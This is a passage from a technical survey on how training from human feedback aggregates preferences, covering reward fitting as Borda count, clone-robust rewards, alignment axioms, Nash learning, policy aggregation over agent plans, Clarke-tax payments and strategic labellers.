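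The case for the majority is stronger if unwanted items do harm. Suppose an approved item is worth 1 and any other item is worth −1. Three a-items then give a total of 3, two a-items and one b-item give 1, and one a-item and two b-items give −1. This assumption fits a constitution better than a menu of responses, because a user can ignore a response she dislikes but not a principle that governs every answer. Proportionality is also a poor aim when the groups disagree about a fact, because approving a wrong answer doesn't entitle 40% of evaluators to 40% of the places.

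But if the a-responses are near copies, a second or third may be worth nothing even to the people who approve it. In that case the mixed bundle has a total value of 5 and the majority's bundle has 3, so we can justify mixing without appealing to fairness.

Majority rule is harder to defend when the same voters form the majority on many decisions. Masařík and colleagues point out that if each yes-or-no decision is settled separately, a group with less than half of the voters may have no influence on any of them, even if its members agree about everything. If the same 60% of voters agreed on 30 decisions, they would win all 30.

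## Which voting rule does training on human feedback apply?

We saw earlier that, under idealised conditions, reward fitting orders responses as the Borda count would. Here we give a short proof, then look at what changes when the conditions fail.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labellers who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a response against itself counting as a tie. The Borda score of a response is then its average share of the votes against a randomly drawn opponent:

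$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\right].$$

Suppose also that there are enough comparisons to reveal these shares exactly, and that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning it can give each response any score without affecting the others. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the rewards $r$ that minimise the loss

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\right].$$

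Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting rewards follow the Borda scores:

1. Raise the reward of one response $y$ slightly and leave the others alone. The loss changes at the rate $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\right]$.
2. At the best fit this rate is zero, so $\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\right] = B(y)$. In other words, the average vote share that the rewards predict for $y$ equals its actual average.
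3. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(t-r(z))\right]$. This function is the same for every response, because they all face the same random opponents, and it always increases with $t$.
4. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The equation in step 2 appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. The proof needs a best fit with finite rewards, which doesn't always exist. If every labeller prefers one response to all the others, raising its reward always improves the fit, so the developer has to stop at some point or penalise large rewards.

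### A response that can't win but changes the winner

In the earlier profile, three evaluators rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B comes first, as it did under the Borda count, although 60% of the evaluators prefer A to B.

| Pair | Evaluators who prefer the first response | Share that the rewards predict |
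|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel for each response. A's actual average is 60%, the same as the average of its predicted shares, 42% and 78%. More data wouldn't help, because no three numbers can reproduce the actual shares.

If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A leads B by 0.41. Whether the developer includes C therefore determines which of the other two gets the higher reward, even though everyone prefers B to C. How often C appears also matters, because B has a higher Borda score than A exactly when C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses.

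The sampled outputs act as the feasible set. A developer could discard every comparison that involves a response the finished system won't be able to give, but would first have to know which responses those are. In practice, the options usually depend on which version of the model produced the samples and how much randomness it used, and nobody chooses them with voting in mind.

### When the pairs aren't random

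Step 3 of the proof fails if the developer compares different responses with different alternatives. Suppose the developer compares A with B and A with C but never B with C. The fitted rewards then put A ahead of both by 0.41 and give B and C the same score, although everyone prefers B to C.

Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda rule isn't defined for arbitrary ways of choosing pairs, and they see no obvious way to extend the theorem. They also apply this point to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, ranks language models with the same Bradley–Terry model, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. A language model's rank may therefore depend partly on which others it was compared with.

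Labellers sometimes rank several outputs instead of choosing between two. Developers usually split a ranking of $K$ outputs into all its pairs, which gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. The top output wins $K-1$ of these, the next wins $K-2$, and so on, so each output's number of wins equals its Borda score. If everyone ranks the same list, the theorem applies directly. If the lists vary in length, someone who ranks nine outputs contributes 36 comparisons and someone who ranks four contributes six, so the first person has more influence unless the developer corrects for this.

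Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, and that it replaces Borda with Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. In our profile, A wins both its majority votes and gets the top reward, whether or not C is on the list. In the earlier cycle with 23 voters, raw vote shares would give Z the highest reward, while majority labels would give all three options the same reward. The drawback is that a 51% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

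### From small gaps to near-certain answers

The last stage of training magnifies the gaps between rewards. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $g$, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\beta g}$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and never gives C, perhaps because a filter blocks it, and let $\beta = 10$. The response that the trained model usually gives then depends on whether the labellers' comparisons included C, even though users never see C. If the comparisons included C, B's lead of 0.31 becomes odds of about 21 to 1, and the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. If they left C out, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

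The starting model also affects the result. If it gave A 99 times as often as B, the trained model would still give A about 82% of the time, even though B has the higher reward. The Borda theorem therefore describes which responses become more common relative to the starting model, not necessarily which response is most common after training.

### Paraphrases as extra candidates

A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the comparison set contains A, C and four versions of B that labellers treat as equally good. C is now only a sixth of the sampled responses, below the 20% that B needs. A gets 58.3% of the votes on average and each version of B gets 56.7%, so A has the highest reward. B lost its lead because the sample includes more wordings of it.

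Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. It requires that when someone adds a near-copy of a response, the copy and the original should get almost the same reward, and existing rewards should barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this requirement.

Their fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. A comparison between two responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights. If A, B and C each covered a third of the space, the four versions of B would share B's third, C would keep its third, and B would lead again. They prove that this method, with a small penalty on large rewards, meets both requirements as long as vote shares change gradually from one response to a similar one.

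That assumption depends on how the developer measures similarity. A crude measure would treat "delete the old tables" and "don't delete the old tables" as near-copies because they share most of their words. The weights also affect which option wins. If C covered only 15% of the space, A would lead. The method keeps the rewards stable when paraphrases appear, but it doesn't settle whether A or B should come first.

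### Rewards that add up scores

So far every response has had its own free score. To score unseen responses, a real reward model relies on features that many responses share. For bundles, the simplest such model scores each item and adds up the scores.

This fails when items complement each other. Suppose the coding agent always makes a backup, and all the labellers share the preferences in the earlier CP-net example, where they want a report only after a deletion. The report's score would have to be positive to match their preference for a report after a deletion, and negative to match their preference for no report otherwise.

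If the developer compares all six pairs of the four plans equally often, these two demands cancel out and the best-fitting score for the report is zero. The reward model then gives equal scores to plans that differ only in the report, even though every labeller agrees on which is better. If comparisons without a deletion are three times as common as those with one, the report's score is about −1.1. The deletion alone then scores higher than the deletion with a report, although every labeller prefers the deletion with a report.

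The developer could add a separate score for choosing the deletion and the report together. Ten items form 45 such pairs, and some preferences depend on three or more items. A large neural network that reads the whole plan can in principle learn these combinations if the comparisons include enough of them.

### Overruling everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a similar failure can occur even when every labeller's preferences are consistent. In their model, each labeller ranks responses by a weighted sum of the responses' features, and the reward is also a weighted sum of those features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model.

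Suppose the features in the counterexample are length and politeness. Sixty percent of the labellers value the two equally, and the other forty percent dislike length and don't care about politeness.

| Response | Length | Politeness |
|---|---:|---:|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks a first, b second and c third, and the minority ranks them in reverse, so each pair splits 60–40. The best fit therefore puts equal gaps between a and b and between b and c. However, a exceeds b only in length, while b exceeds c in both length and politeness. The gaps can be equal only if politeness has zero weight, and the fitted reward is about 0.27 times the length.

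If we add a very close copy of each response, the fit barely changes, because each original comparison now appears four times. Suppose the copy of c is slightly shorter and slightly more polite than c, with the gain in politeness twice the loss in length. Everyone prefers the copy, the majority because it is more polite and the minority because it is shorter. But the copy scores lower than c, because the reward depends almost entirely on length.

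Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that this can happen with a broad family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. These losses also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to follow the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences on all pairs fit into a single ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the same counterexample works here, because a weighted sum of features could have produced the majority's ranking.

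Unrestricted rewards always respect unanimous preferences, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. They still violate pairwise majority consistency, as our A, B and C example showed. The failure of unanimity therefore comes from limits on the reward function, and we might expect a more flexible function to avoid it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) tested this idea mathematically in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They found that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters can't exceed a suitable limit. They explain that large reward gaps increase the loss when labellers disagree, which limits the gaps the fit can use. The fit therefore favours the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest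 differences, and it can rank two similar, rarely compared responses in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on the right one.

These are worst-case examples, and they get larger as the reward function becomes more flexible. The construction uses eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A large reward model trained on a handful of responses per prompt may be flexible enough to avoid the problem on its training pairs, but this doesn't guarantee that it will on new ones. Complete agreement is also unusual among many labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few principles in a constitution. A violation could then give a less helpful and more toxic response a higher reward than a better one.

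Developers can avoid these problems in at least two ways. One is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even then. Another is to stop minimising a loss. Ge, Halpern and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule so that it fills the ranking from the top, considering only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a method based on linear programming and proves that its rewards respect unanimity, pairwise majorities, Condorcet winners and options that most voters rank first. Both methods would require developers to replace a standard part of their training process.

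### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

When majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function can agree with all of them, because numbers can't be ordered in a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes such cycles from the absence of a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle, but a cycle can also exist among less popular responses when there is a Condorcet winner.

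Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without a reward for each response. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random labeller prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this is a maximal lottery, which always selects A in our profile.

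For a real language model, the result is only an approximation. The list of possible responses is practically endless, so developers train the policy by self-play against earlier versions of itself. The predicted preferences also contain errors, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and never gives C, the trained policy gives A about 73% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and almost always with a weight of 0.01.

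Paraphrases can also cause problems for Nash learning. Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### How much welfare each method can lose

In the earlier model of noisy votes, where $\eta$ measures how consistently people vote for what they value more, maximal lotteries had the lowest worst-case distortion, $D(\eta)$. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic $\eta$ is about 4.6, which means someone picks her worst option over her best 1% of the time. $D(\eta)$ is then about 2.34.

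In that setting, the rules could choose any option, but training keeps the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy that is equally close. Nash learning keeps the guarantee of $D(\eta)$ under this limit, but RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

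We can see why in a version of their example with $\eta = 5$ and three responses, F, G and H.

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to the other 3% | Average value | Share who choose it over H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose the developer samples H 200 times as often as F or G. Nearly all the evidence about F and G then comes from comparisons with H. G does slightly better in these, so it gets the higher reward. About 71% of people would choose F over G, but the data contain very few comparisons between the two.

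Suppose H is by far the best response and has the highest reward, but the starting model almost never gives it and splits its answers between F and G. The limit on moving away from the starting model lets training shift all the probability to F or to G, but not to H. RLHF shifts nearly all the probability to G, which gives people less than a sixth of the value they would get from F. With $\eta = 10$ and a much smaller minority, F can be worth about 500 times as much as G.

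Nash learning would choose F here. Its policy competes only with policies that stay close to the starting model, and those almost never produce H, so the vote between F and G determines the result.

The example depends on a big mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the starting model gives. Developers would avoid this mismatch by drawing the compared responses from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of $\eta$.

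Some of the loss comes from asking each person for only one comparison, which can't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of voter types, if preferences are weighted sums of features and some mild conditions hold. The time people take to choose may also partly indicate how much they care.

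### Choosing a loss to match a voting rule

If the loss function determines the voting rule, a developer could choose the rule first and then design a loss for it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two such losses that work with ordinary gradient-based training.

Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the response that a labeller preferred, minus the reward of the other one. The Soft Kemeny loss is

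$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}.$$

When $\tau$ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the rewards match the labeller's choice and close to 1 if they don't. The total loss therefore roughly counts disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises. In our profile, this loss favours the order A, B, C, and it still favours A over B when C is left out of the comparisons. But the loss curve is flat at both ends, so if the rewards are badly wrong about a pair, a small correction hardly changes the loss and training may stall. The Bradley–Terry loss is steepest for those pairs.

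The Soft Copeland loss is $-s(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$, where $s$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off for large reward gaps $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly those gaps are penalised. An and colleagues prove that, for any single pair in isolation, this loss gives the majority's choice the higher reward. They also claim that it corresponds to Copeland's rule, but their proof doesn't establish this, because it takes the rewards as given and counts wins by those rewards rather than by the voters' majorities.

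A short calculation suggests that the loss follows a different rule. If a share $p$ of labellers prefer the first of two responses, and $\Delta$ is now the first response's lead, the average loss is $-(2p-1)\,s(\Delta)$ plus the penalty. A pair that splits 90–10 therefore counts four times as much as one that splits 60–40, while Copeland's rule counts them equally. With a sharp curve and a tiny penalty, minimising the total again gives Kemeny's rule. In the 23-voter cycle, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, but this loss would put Y first.

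The experiments can't settle the question. An and colleagues simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options and fitted one free score per option. When there was a stable majority, soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner, but Kemeny's rule would normally find it too. The choice of loss did matter, since the Bradley–Terry loss often missed Condorcet winners that the two new losses found. Nobody has yet reported whether this difference also appears in a language model with shared parameters and a few labels per prompt.

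### The case that RLHF respects majorities

Most of these criticisms assume that many people judge every pair, but in practice a pair often gets a single label. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and chooses Condorcet winners if each comparison gets only one evaluator's label.

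The assumption is realistic, but it means that the "majority" for each pair in RLHF is a single annotator's choice. With one label per pair, every recorded vote is unanimous, so fitting the rewards to those labels has the same effect as fitting them to majority labels.

Suppose the developer asks a randomly chosen evaluator about each pair in our profile. A majority of the five evaluators prefers A to each alternative, but the labels rank A first only 36% of the time, when both of A's comparisons go to evaluators who prefer it. The labels rank B first 40% of the time and form a cycle the remaining 24%.

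A reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If it treats similar comparisons on different prompts alike, it will average conflicting labels from different people into vote shares, and the fitted rewards will probably behave more like Borda scores again. The size of this effect depends on the model and the data, and the theorem about single labels doesn't cover it.

It's also debatable whether a reward model should meet majority criteria. Dai and Fleisig point out that the rule "an option that most voters rank first should win" has no clear meaning for a model that scores responses without choosing a winner. Kim and colleagues deliberately let their proportional policies violate pairwise majority consistency at every setting except the one that always gives the Condorcet winner. A developer who wants a model's answers to reflect several groups would consider this violation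 a strength.

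## How can preferences over an agent's plans be combined?

Voting rules need a list of options, and the list of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If a plan has ten steps and the agent can do each step in three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans before constraints rule any out.

A sensible agent also reacts to what it finds, such as by acting differently when tests fail than when they pass. A complete plan is therefore a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. An agent with 243 possible situations and six actions in each has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even if it never chooses at random.

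### Policies as shares of time

A Markov decision process describes an agent's task by its possible states, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, but the state can include any history that matters, such as whether a backup exists. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and here each evaluator has her own reward function.

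A policy's occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Evaluator $i$'s average reward per step is then

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

A policy affects her reward only through these shares. The shares also determine the policy, because the probability of an action in a state is its share divided by the share of time the agent spends in that state.

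Not every set of shares is feasible. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Suppose an agent does maintenance indefinitely and has to make a new backup after every deletion before it does anything else. Otherwise it can delete tables, tidy code or write documentation. It must then spend as many steps on backups as on deletions. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the shares for deletions, tidying and documentation, the condition is

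$$2x + y + z = 1.$$

The agent can therefore spend at most half its time on deletions. The feasible shares form a triangle, and each corner corresponds to a policy that picks the same option whenever the agent has a choice.

All the conditions are linear, so the feasible set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains every average of any two of its points. With 243 states and six actions, each point is a set of 1,458 shares, which a computer can handle much more easily than a list of 10¹⁸⁹ policies.

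### Ranking by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats every point in the polytope as an option. Each policy has infinitely many others ranked below it, so the method measures their volume instead of counting them. An evaluator's score for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume that she likes less, which equals the probability that she prefers the policy to a point drawn uniformly at random from it.

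Doubling someone's rewards doesn't change her scores. This is useful because developers sometimes infer rewards from how a person behaves, and behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of those rewards. If a developer added up the inferred rewards, whoever happened to have the biggest numbers would have the most influence.

Several voting rules carry over to these scores:

- Borda picks the policy with the highest total score.
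- Approval voting sets a level, such as 0.9, and picks the policy that the most evaluators score at least that highly. At a level of 1, this is plurality.
- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest score as high as possible.
- The proportional veto core contains the policies that survive when any x% of the evaluators can veto x% of the volume.

### Three evaluators and three actions

Suppose a task has only one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses between actions A, B and C. The policies again form a triangle. Three evaluators each care about a different action and want the agent to choose it as often as possible.

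The policies that use A at least a share $t$ of the time form a smaller triangle with sides $1-t$ times as long, so it fills $(1-t)^2$ of the original's area. The uniform policy uses each action a third of the time, so it lies in everyone's top $(1-1/3)^2 = 4/9$, and each evaluator gives it a score of 5/9. Any other policy uses some action less than a third of the time and gets a lower score from the evaluator who cares about that action.

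The result changes if each evaluator instead dislikes a different action and doesn't care about the other two.

| Policy | Scores if each likes a different action | Total | Scores if each dislikes a different action | Total |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Each action a third of the time | 5/9, 5/9, 5/9 | 5/3 | 4/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 4/3 |
| A and B, half the time each | 3/4, 3/4, 0 | 3/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1 | 3/2 |
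| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The max-quantile rule picks the uniform policy in both cases. Borda also picks it in the first case, but in the second it picks a policy that always takes the same action, which gives two people their best outcome and the third her worst. The result of approval voting depends on the approval level. When people have different favourite actions and the level is 0.75, the winning policy splits its time between two actions and never takes the third person's favourite.

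One way to find a policy in the proportional veto core is to let the n evaluators take turns removing the policies they like least from those that remain, with each removing 1/n of the original volume. If three evaluators each favour a different action, the resulting policy takes the first evaluator's favourite about 18% of the time, the second's 24% and the third's 58%. The veto core protects everyone from very bad results, but this method gives a large advantage to whoever goes last.

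Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that scores at least $1/e$, or about 37%, with every evaluator, however many there are. The centroid of the polytope, the average of all its points, achieves this. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. With one state and three actions, the guarantee is 4/9, and the case with three disliked actions shows that it can't be higher. The paper uses the case with different favourites to show this, but the uniform policy scores 5/9 there. The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the max-quantile rule can often do much better than this guaranteed minimum.

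Volume also depends on how the developer lists the actions. Suppose the developer splits A into two versions that all three evaluators treat as the same. The policies now form a tetrahedron, and a larger share of its volume lies where the agent often uses some version of A. If each evaluator has a different favourite, the max-quantile rule then picks a policy that uses the two versions of A about 53% of the time in total, up from 33% before the split. Paraphrases caused a similar problem for reward models, and a developer who uses volumes needs a way to decide which actions are really different.

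### Computing and testing the rules

A standard linear program can check whether a policy can give every evaluator a score of at least $q$, once we know how much reward each of them needs for that score. This works because the reward requirements are linear. The max-quantile rule repeats the check with different values of $q$ to narrow down the highest one possible.

Plurality is much harder to compute. Two evaluators' favourite policies may need different actions in the same state, and the rule has to find the largest group of evaluators without such conflicts. Alamdari and colleagues prove that even approximating the size of this group well is NP-hard. Approval voting is NP-hard for levels above 7/8, and the difficulty of Borda is an open question. Alamdari and colleagues solve these problems with integer programming, which was fast enough in their tests.

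Those tests simulate an inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. The evaluators care about different warehouses, and in the larger test one evaluator's penalties for an incident could be up to 40 times another's. The table gives averages over ten simulations. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means that all evaluators do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the evaluators' rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

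| Rule | Gini, 5 evaluators | Nash welfare, 5 evaluators | Gini, 10 evaluators | Nash welfare, 10 evaluators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The max-quantile rule and Borda did well, while plurality satisfied one evaluator and almost none of the others. But the comparison with the first two rules is a little unfair, because they used the raw rewards and were scored on rescaled ones. Rescaling the rewards first would fix this. The method also needs better algorithms before it can handle more than thousands of states, actions or evaluators, and a language model that writes code has far more states than that.

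### Rating whole runs or single steps

All of this assumes that the developer knows each evaluator's rewards. The developer could learn them by asking each evaluator to rate every step an agent takes, or to rate whole trajectories, which are records of what the agent did from start to finish.

We can infer the value of single steps from ratings of whole runs. If Ruth rates a run with only a backup at −2 and a run with a backup and a deletion at 1, the deletion must be worth 3 to her. If every run she sees contains both steps or neither, we learn only that together they are worth 1. That is enough to judge other runs with both steps or neither, but not a run with only a backup.

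Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a general result. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in each run add up to its rating. With $n$ rated runs of $H$ steps each, the error in the predicted value of a policy is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the developer considers and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ is large if the policy often takes actions that are rare in the rated runs. They conclude that, with good coverage, learning from whole runs is no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in $H$. The result also extends to pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

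Those polynomial factors can matter a lot to someone who pays for labels. Under this bound, doubling the length of the runs could require eight times as many runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that labeling each step, rather than only whether the final answer was right, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for a 20-step chain of reasoning and 21.7 for a 100-step chain. Jia and colleagues' result allows for gaps of this size.

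A more basic problem is that people may not know which whole plan is better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. They first said which of two plans they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. Their preferences correctly predicted which plan helped people more less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People tended to prefer short plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. They also did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had not, so the mismatch between preference and helpfulness wasn't just a matter of personal taste.

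A voting rule would combine these mistaken preferences without correcting them. The study suggests that evaluators should see what a plan led to before they vote on it, at least when they care mainly about results. It doesn't show that rating steps would be better, and its plans were instructions for people to follow, not records of an agent's work.

More detailed feedback takes more time to give, and people don't always agree on it. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes to check a single run for false claims. Two AI researchers in *LocalLSTC* (2026) labelled the failures in 185 runs and gave exactly the same set of labels to 63.2% of them. Two annotators in *AlphaDiana* (2026) agreed on 86.8% of their decisions about 17 types of error, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.472.

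*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 for coding agents. Because there were more than 63,000 steps to label, its annotators reviewed labels that a language model had drafted. Some of their agreement may come from seeing the same draft. These studies also asked people to find errors, not to state their preferences.

Rating plans in stages may be a good compromise between rating whole plans and rating single steps. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that checks of whole runs miss specific failures, while scores for single steps are noisy and costly. Its automated judge, which reviews runs in stages, was over 85% better at telling runs apart than one that judged whole runs. For human evaluators, it would make sense to keep dependent steps in the same stage. Someone like Ruth can give a clearer opinion of a backup followed by a deletion than of the backup alone.

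### Paying to change the result

People may rate plans dishonestly, even when the ratings are otherwise good. Alamdari and colleagues expect that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has a counterpart for policies, so no reasonable rule would be strategy-proof. Payments can get around the theorem, because each person then cares about what she pays as well as which plan wins.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed using the Clarke tax to combine the preferences of software agents that have their own goals and must agree on what to do next. Each agent reports how much each option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. Any agent whose vote changed the result pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from the change.

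We can apply it to the choice between neither step, the backup alone and both steps, with values that fit the evaluators' earlier votes.

| Evaluator | Neither | Backup | Both | Tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ruth | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 0 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The winning plan is to do neither step. Without Ruth, the backup alone would have won, giving the other two people a total value of 1. They now get 0, so Ruth pays a tax of 1. This leaves her with −1, which is better than the −2 she would have got from the backup. If she exaggerated enough to make both steps win, she would pay 3 for a plan worth 1 to her. Reporting her true values is her best choice whatever the others report, and the rule picks the plan with the highest total value. Majority voting on each step would have picked the backup alone.

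The tax has to leave the group. If the three evaluators shared it equally, Omar could claim that the backup was worth 2.5 to him. The result would stay the same, but Ruth's tax would rise to 1.5 and Omar would get a third of the increase. If the money is lost, the group ends up with −3, which is worse than the −1 from majority voting. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest dividing the agents into separate voting groups that pay their taxes to one another, perhaps in work instead of money. They note that the total tax generally falls as a group grows, because a single vote rarely changes the result.

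Coalitions can still cheat. If Ruth and Ines each claim that doing neither step is worth 5 to them, that option would still win if either of their votes were removed, so neither pays anything. Ephrati and Rosenschein left this problem open. They also warned that agents may lie about their goals if an organiser uses those goals to work out the best option directly, instead of using them only to list options for a vote.

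*Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (1996) used the tax again. Nissim and Brafman (2013) used a more general version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, to find the lowest-cost joint plan for selfish agents. Payments make more sense for software with a budget than for people who judge an AI system. A rich evaluator could afford to report much larger values than a poor one, and few labellers would accept a job in which they might owe the developer money.

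### When the plan runs only once

Like a maximal lottery, the uniform policy is easier to defend when the agent acts many times, because every evaluator then gets roughly a third of what she wants. If the agent acts only once, one evaluator gets everything she wants and the other two get nothing. The volume scores don't reflect this difference, because the occupancy measure assigns a third to each action in both cases.

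The $1/e$ guarantee therefore applies to an evaluator's prospects before the draw, and it assumes that she judges a lottery by its average reward. Someone who would rather have a mediocre plan for certain than a coin toss between a good one and a disaster doesn't fit this model.

A lottery over plans also has to draw a complete plan. Suppose a team assigns a 50% chance to doing both the backup and the deletion, and a 50% chance to doing neither. If a separate coin toss decided each step, the agent would delete tables without a backup a quarter of the time. A policy in a Markov decision process avoids this if the state records whether there is a backup.

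Ephrati and Rosenschein describe a procedure in which agents first cooperate to reach a state close to all their goals, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. This leaves less to chance than a lottery at the start, and if the agents share the work, each may expect to do better. Similarly, a team could have its coding agent do everything that nobody objects to and draw lots only over the rest.

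If the same disagreement will come up again, taking turns is better than a lottery because nobody can lose several times in a row through bad luck. For a single plan, a lottery seems acceptable when the stakes are about equal and someone can undo the result. It's much less acceptable for deleting a database, because a fair draw wouldn't restore Ines's tables. The team could let any evaluator remove an irreversible step before the draw, although this would favour people who want the agent to do nothing.

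## What happens when feedback is strategic?

A labeller who compares two responses helps decide how a model will behave, so she may answer in whatever way gets her the model she wants. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for $k$ labellers who each compare $n$ pairs of responses. Each labeller values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. She uses her true weights if she is honest, but a strategic labeller chooses as if she had different weights when that leads to a policy she likes better.

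### Exaggerating a preference

Some training methods are designed for labellers who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeller's weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward, allowing for estimation error. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for the worst-off labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that neither is strategy-proof.

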